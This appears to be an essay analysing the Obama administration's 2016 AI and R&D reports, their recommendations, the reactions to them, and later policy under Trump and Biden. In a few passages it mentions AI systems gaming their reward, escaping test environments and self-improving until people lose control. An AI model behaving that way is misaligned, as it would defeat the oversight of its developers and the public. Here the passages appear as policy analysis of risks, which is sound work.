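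Obama addressed AI policy most directly in an aside. Asked why science was under attack, he said that every scientific revolution threatens existing arrangements, and gave self-driving cars as an example. He said many Americans earned a good living by driving, so their worry was understandable. Cities were already fighting over Uber and taxi licences, he added, but "driverless Uber" would be harder still. Uber's engineering lead had been on the industry panel that morning.

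Obama said that chief executives who offered him lessons in leadership had a simpler job than his. Their suggestions would be "terrific", he said, if he only had to make a product, without worrying about whether poor people could afford it or whether an app had unintended consequences. But he said government has to take on the problems nobody else wants, such as caring for veterans, and cannot just "blow up" the systems it has inherited. For example, he wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, to rethink its rules for genetic treatments, but he did not want to abolish it, because somebody has to keep quack remedies off the market. This is the second stage of the approach he described in *Wired*, when an existing regulator adapts its rules as a technology matures.

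Obama also talked about false information, less than four weeks before the presidential election. He said everything online "looks like it might be true". When Americans had three television networks, he said, most of them trusted a common body of facts, and the wilder stories stayed in the supermarket tabloids. He wanted "some sort of curating function that people agree to", but ruled out censorship. He admitted he had no perfect answer for how to do this. The closest he came was education. He said the human brain was the most important curator, and that science teaching would help children sort true from false.

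### His statements since leaving office

Obama repeatedly discussed AI's effect on jobs. In his first speech abroad after the presidency, he warned that technologies such as AI could widen inequality and cause unrest (Kowitt, 2017, *Why Barack Obama Is Worried About the Future of Work*). By November 2023, he thought AI would probably be as disruptive as its supporters expected, according to Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs*.

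Obama's view of who would lose out to AI has changed. In 2016 he expected highly skilled people to do very well. At Hamilton College in April 2025, he said AI could already write code better than 60 or 70 per cent of programmers, according to Black Enterprise's *Former President Barack Obama Weighs In On The Human Touch Vs. AI*.

He also now wants more from government. He called for a "public regulatory structure" to steer AI, which he noted was in the hands of private companies, and said he had not yet seen an effective one. He made these remarks in conversations described in the Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*, one of them with a member of its 2025–26 European programme. He also wanted safeguards for AI agents, and watermarks to help people tell real content from fabricated content, a more technical remedy than the one he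 had offered in Pittsburgh. This is consistent with his view in 2016, when he already expected regulation to increase as the technology matured. But he now talks about the next five to ten years, and expects the economy to change more in that time than the public understands.

Obama's larger shift is on safety. At a Democratic fundraiser in September 2026, he said that AI could be "dangerous" if not properly managed, according to Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026). He advised candidates to present plans for ensuring safety, protecting children and responding to job losses, according to a transcript from his office quoted in Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He still expected AI to speed up the search for new medicines. He had also offered to be a sounding board for AI executives and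 had spoken with Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Сизов's summary of the *New York Times* report, *Обама закликає демократів мати «чіткий план» захисту штучного інтелекту* (2026).

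## The two AI reports and what followed from them

The NSTC subcommittee the White House had set up in May wrote the AI report. Felten and Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, co-chaired the subcommittee, and Terah Lyons was its executive secretary. Holdren and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the report's cover letter. A separate task force wrote the R&D plan, which came out with the AI report and covers only research the government should fund.

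Neither document created a legal duty. The National Science and Technology Council made 23 recommendations in the AI report, 19 of them to parts of the federal government. It did not ask Congress for a new law in any of them.

| Recommendations | Subject | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Public good | Try AI on social problems; release government data for training it |
| 3–4 | Government's own use | Help agencies use AI and share good practice |
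| 5–6 | Expertise | Bring technical experts into decisions on regulation |
| 7–9 | Cars and aircraft | Share safety data; automate air traffic management; keep adapting the rules |
| 10–12 | Monitoring | Track AI milestones at home and abroad, with industry's help |
| 13–15 | Research and jobs | Fund basic research; study the AI workforce; report on automation by the end of 2016 |
| 16–19 | Fairness and safety | Check systems that affect individuals; teach ethics; develop safety engineering |
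| 20–22 | Foreign policy and cybersecurity | Plan international work on AI; connect AI and security experts |
| 23 | Weapons | Finish a single policy on autonomous weapons |

### Starting from existing rules

The subcommittee wanted regulators to start with the product, working out which risks AI adds to a car or an aircraft and which it removes. They would then ask whether existing rules already cover the risk, and adapt the rules if not. If the changes made compliance expensive or slowed useful inventions, regulators would look for a cheaper way to get the same safety.

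Drones were the clearest example. A rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed widespread commercial drone flights for the first time. The drones had to weigh less than 55 pounds and fly by day, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. The Federal Aviation Administration planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety accumulated.

Self-driving cars were harder. American roads had about one death for every 100 million vehicle miles, so a car that matched human drivers had to cope with very rare situations, such as needing to cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash. Learning software handles a rare case more reliably if its training data include a similar one, but carmakers had no system like the airlines' for sharing incident data. The subcommittee therefore asked the Department of Transportation to help companies share more data.

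This method works well where an agency is already in charge, but less well for a program that can write computer code, give medical advice and draft contracts, because no single regulator is responsible for it. Few such programs existed in 2016.

The subcommittee stressed that software can be biased even if its developers are not. In an example it borrowed from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a program trained to spot false names learns that unusual first names are more often false. The rule may work for the population as a whole, but it will wrongly flag more people from a small ethnic group with distinctive names, simply because the group is small. The subcommittee asked agencies to verify the fairness of systems that inform decisions about individuals. It also asked them to review their grant terms so that states and cities would not spend federal money on systems without evidence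 of fairness. That would use the government's spending power in place of new law, much as Calo had suggested in May.

The subcommittee set a strict safety standard, writing that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" unless its developers could be justifiably confident that it was safe and controllable. Most engineering fields had started as crafts and matured into professions with established theory, while machine learning was still "as much art as science". But the recommendation on safety engineering was addressed to AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies, and no agency was given the job of checking whether a system met the standard.

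The weapons section also started from existing rules. A 2012 Defense Department directive required senior officials to review any weapon that could select and attack targets by itself, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive neither banned nor encouraged such weapons. In international talks, some countries focused on whether people kept "meaningful human control" over decisions to kill. The United States objected that nobody had defined the phrase, and insisted that the existing laws of war applied to every weapon.

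### Would the right policies be the same either way?

The AI report devotes about a page to General AI. The NSTC's Committee on Technology, which reviewed the report, agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. The committee acknowledged the fear that machines might improve themselves until people lost control of them, leaving humanity "extinct at worst". But it concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended dealing with today's security, privacy and safety problems to prepare the country for larger ones, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

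There is a good case for this. Bostrom had recommended four research topics to OSTP, and two of them also appear in Amodei's paper, which uses a cleaning robot as its example: overseeing a system with little feedback and stopping it from gaming its reward. Work on these two problems is useful for both robots and superintelligence. Even Soares, who took the danger very seriously, had advised against broad regulation.

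But several policies would change if the fears were justified, starting with the pace of development. If nobody knows how to control a very capable system, faster progress leaves less time to learn how. The subcommittee wanted more AI, and quoted Jason Furman, chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, as saying his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

Regulators would also have to act earlier. Rules for cars and drones mainly protect the public once a product is on the road or in the air. A system that could escape its test environment might do harm before it became a product, so the government would need rules for laboratories. It would also want to require companies to report on their work. It would seek international agreements on what not to build, whereas the AI report recommends international cooperation mainly to advance research.

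At least one precaution made sense whether or not superintelligence was a serious prospect. The Association for the Advancement of AI, which doubted that it was, told OSTP that machines were starting to make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people could monitor. In the extracts MIRI published, the association suggested that the government consider limiting speed and scale in some settings. None of the 23 recommendations addresses such limits.

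The committee's argument therefore depends on its forecast, although the committee said the argument held whether or not the fears were justified. If General AI is many decades away, a government loses little by waiting to add inspectors, reporting rules and treaties. If it might come sooner, the delay matters, because these take years to set up.

### The R&D plan

Research was the one area where the administration did make some provision for the long term. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of IARPA, who had spoken at the June safety workshop, led the task force that wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). It has seven strategies:

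1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective ways for people and AI to work together.
3. Understand and address AI's ethical, legal and social implications.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public data and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure AI with standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand the need for AI researchers.

The fourth strategy ends with a paragraph on software that might one day rewrite itself. The task force wanted research on checking that such a system still followed its designers' original goals and on confining it during evaluation. It also wanted methods for a system to infer what its users value, and sets of values that the system provably could not alter. MIRI and Bostrom had been asking for research on similar topics, some of which make little sense to study unless the long-term concern is at least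 partly right.

The plan provided no new funding, however. Federal News Network reported that it set objectives for agencies to pursue within their own missions and budgets, without dictating their agendas. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, slightly more than Obama guessed in *Wired*, and the plan does not specify how much of this should go to safety.

### How people responded

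MIRI called the AI report "very promising". It was pleased that the report acknowledged the debate about AI risk and called for research on longer-term capabilities. It reprinted the whole General AI passage, including the conclusion that concern about General AI should have little effect on policy. This was a generous reading, but MIRI had mainly been asking for research, which the administration had now endorsed in two documents.

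The most detailed criticism came from scholars at Oxford who thought the government was leaving too much to industry. Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, compared the AI report with reports from the European Parliament and the British House of Commons, and found that none of the three had a long-term vision of what AI should do for society. They argued against waiting for AI to mature before regulating it, which Obama had more or less proposed in *Wired*, and wrote that AI fitted poorly into existing rules. They called self-regulation through bodies such as the Partnership on AI a good step but too limited, because it would tend to favour the industry's goals.

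The European draft was more ambitious. It proposed an agency for robotics and AI, a register of smart robots and a charter of ethics for their designers. But the charter would not have been binding, and the draft left out AI without a robot body, which includes most of the systems people now worry about.

Cath and colleagues also complained that the Americans relied on transparency without recommending specific ways to achieve it. This is a little harsh, because the subcommittee described several, including black-box testing, in which testers feed a system invented cases and watch what it does. But it did not require anyone to use them. The stronger objection is that the subcommittee did not say who had the authority to decide whether data are unbiased.

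### The report on jobs and the change of president

The administration carried out the fifteenth recommendation on time, publishing *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (Executive Office of the President, 2016) on 20 December, a month before Obama left office. Researchers' estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 per cent. The range is wide largely because the high estimate counts whole occupations as automatable, while the low one is based on the separate tasks within each job. For comparison, shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 per cent of American jobs every three months, and other businesses created slightly more.

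The economists expected low-paid and less educated workers to suffer most, and a White House summary named drivers and cashiers. They also considered the less familiar possibility that the gains might go to a very small group of "superstars" and dominant companies instead of to skilled workers in general. They proposed investing in AI, educating people for future jobs, and helping workers through the change. This help included stronger unemployment insurance and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

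*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* acknowledges that most of the measures it recommends would be important even without AI. The Committee on Technology had reasoned in the same way about General AI. Both arguments made the recommendations easier to defend but gave the next administration little reason to treat AI as a special problem.

The R&D plan lasted longer than anything else from October 2016, although Cath and colleagues, writing early in Donald Trump's first term, saw little interest in the subject and feared that the plan would "remain only aspirational". According to *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, Trump's administration ordered a revision in August 2018, and Trump signed an order launching the American AI Initiative in February 2019. The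 Select Committee on AI revised the plan, keeping all seven strategies and adding an eighth, on partnerships with industry. Under President Joe Biden, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) kept the eight and added a ninth, on international collaboration.

Part of the reason is that the headings are broad enough for almost any government. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, observed in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence R&D Plan* (2025) that the plan had always reflected the priorities of the administration in power. A continuing list of strategies is therefore only modest evidence that Obama's priorities continued too. In *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) compared American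 and European policy again after Trump's first term and judged that the United States had more to improve than Europe.

In April 2025, during Trump's second term, OSTP asked the public how the plan could be "rewritten" to keep the country competitive, according to FedScoop. By then AI was a much bigger political subject. A request earlier that year for ideas for a general AI Action Plan had drawn more than 10,000 comments, compared with 161 in 2016. The government's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI.

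Trump also came to Carnegie Mellon, on 15 July 2025, for the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit. The summit was about building the data centres and power plants to run AI, which Obama's conference had presented mainly as a subject for research. Companies announced more than $90 billion of investment.

### Keeping the government informed

The twelfth recommendation was that industry should keep the government informed about its progress in AI, including whether it was likely to reach important milestones soon. Commercial laboratories regularly published their findings in 2016, but the subcommittee warned that competition might make them more secretive and their progress harder to monitor. The subcommittee still relied on companies to volunteer the information.

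In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 made reporting compulsory for the largest developers. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order applied to companies training potentially dangerous models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold above any model known at the time. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Officials could check this information more easily than a company's guess about the next milestone.

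Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The new administration wanted its AI Action Plan to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, according to Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025).

By late 2026 the administration was taking advanced AI more seriously but still preferred cooperation. On 29 September it unveiled a "super intelligence" executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. This approach is closer to the 2016 recommendation than to Biden's order. It has the weakness the subcommittee had identified, which is that a company in a close race has reasons not to disclose how far ahead it is.

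### "Very unlikely" within 20 years

In the covering letter to the AI report, Holdren and Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years (by October 2036). The letter introducing the jobs report ten weeks later, which they also signed, used only "unlikely", and they did not explain the change.

The first version was hard to reconcile with the AI report's own evidence. The survey of researchers it cites pointed to General AI by about 2040, only four years after the period ended. The subcommittee had reason to discount the survey, since a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most had put General AI about 20 years away. But it also cited a study in which technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss, a finding that applies equally to the subcommittee's own forecast.

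Half of the 20 years have now passed, and AI has reached some of the milestones that researchers suggested at the workshops. To illustrate transfer learning, the subcommittee imagined a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. A single language model now does all three tasks. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Progress on household robots, another suggested milestone, has been slower.

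In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, many of whom still expected full human-level AI to come after 2036. Their combined answers put the chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047, provided that science continued without major disruption. Outperforming people is a higher standard than matching them, and AI has advanced a great deal since the survey. Holdren and Smith may yet be right about the date, but a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2036 makes "very unlikely" too confident a basis for deciding that the concern could wait.
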